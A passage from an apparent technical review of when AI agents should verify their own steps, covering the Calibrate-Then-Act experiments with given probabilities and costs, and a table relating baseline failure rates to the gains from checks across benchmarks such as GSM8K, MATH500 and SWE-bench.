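An agent could also decide for itself when to check. Ding and colleagues reduced the error in one model's estimates of its own accuracy by refitting confidence scores. They also tested whether an agent makes better decisions when given good probabilities. Their method, Calibrate-Then-Act, gives the agent explicit probabilities and costs and lets it decide what to do.

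Their simplest test is a game with three boxes, one of which holds a prize. The agent knows the chance that each box is the right one. It can commit to a box or first open one to look, which multiplies any later prize by a discount factor γ. In a test of 100 games, Qwen3-8B followed the researchers' rule for the best policy in 23% of games without the probabilities and 94% with them. Its average reward rose from 0.476 to 0.625, compared with 0.649 for the rule itself. With the probabilities but without step-by-step reasoning, it followed the rule only 20% of the time.

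The rule is to commit once a box's probability exceeds γ, and otherwise to look in the likeliest box. This is sensible but not always optimal with three boxes. If the probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10% and γ is 0.65, an agent following the rule looks first. Looking and then choosing the best option gives an expected reward of 0.585, while committing at once gives 0.60. The 94% therefore measures agreement with a good but not quite optimal rule.

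The gains were much smaller on more realistic tasks. In one, the agent answered factual questions and could look up information first. Doing so reduced the reward for a correct answer to between 0.10 and 0.65 of its full value.

| Policy | Questions looked up | Correct | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never look up | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always look up | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Agent decides | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
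| Agent decides, given its chance of being right | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

The two fixed policies earn almost the same, and both earn much less than the selective ones. An owner could get much of the gain without estimating anything for individual questions. A rule that looks up every question when the multiplier is above 0.39 and none when it is below would earn about 0.26, based on the average accuracies in the table. The agent's own judgement adds about 0.02, and the explicit probabilities add another 0.01.

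In the other task, the agent had to read a data file in an unknown format. It could test one feature of the format at a time, or guess the format, then write and run code. With the probabilities, the average reward rose from 0.229 to 0.240 without further training and from 0.259 to 0.268 with it.

Agents without the probabilities always tested the format before running any code, whatever the costs, even after training on the reward. Agents with the probabilities ran code first more often when the cost of running it was low, and tested more when it was high. The features had an average predictability of about 67%, so a guess at all three would be right only about 30% of the time if they were independent. Always testing first was therefore a reasonable policy here, and the inflexible agents lost little by it. The experiment shows that a model can reason about when to check if it is given the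 probabilities, but may not learn to do so from rewards alone.

### Failure rates and the gain from checks

Together, the experiments support a central prediction of the value-of-information models, that checking every step is worthwhile only when the error rate is high. The table orders the tests by how often the agent or model failed without checks, and gives the change in success rate in percentage points. For the coding tasks, it shows results for the small base model at every step and for the best trained gate.

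| Test | Failed without checks | Change with no gate | Change with a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7% | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 24% | −4.2 | – |
| SWE-bench Verified, MiniMax | 25% | +0.9 | +1.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek | 27% | −0.1 | +1.7 |
| MATH500 | 41% | +16.5 | +17.3 |
| VisualWebArena | 55% | +9 | – |
| OSWorld, every five steps | 78% | +5 | – |

Checks without a gate gained at least 5 points in the three tests where the failure rate was above 40%, and less than 1 point in the other four. In all four tests that included a gate, using it did better than checking nothing or checking everything. The kind of check also varied between the tests, so the failure rate can't explain the whole pattern.

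A high failure rate does not guarantee that checks will help. Interrupting Qwen-3-8B lowered its success rate even on GAIA, where it usually failed. The strong robot models in RESCUE better fit the pattern of checks helping more when failures are common, because these models rarely failed and no monitor was clearly worth using.

Most of these comparisons show which policy did best, but not whether an owner could have predicted this beforehand. Testing that requires measuring the error rate and costs on one set of runs and forecasting the results on another. The GPT-6 Astra checkpoint tests did this successfully for the interval between checks, but only for arithmetic with a perfect checker. AMV-Guard also fitted its probabilities in advance, with mixed results across agent models. The CHI study compared its schedule for human supervisors only with a single check at the end.
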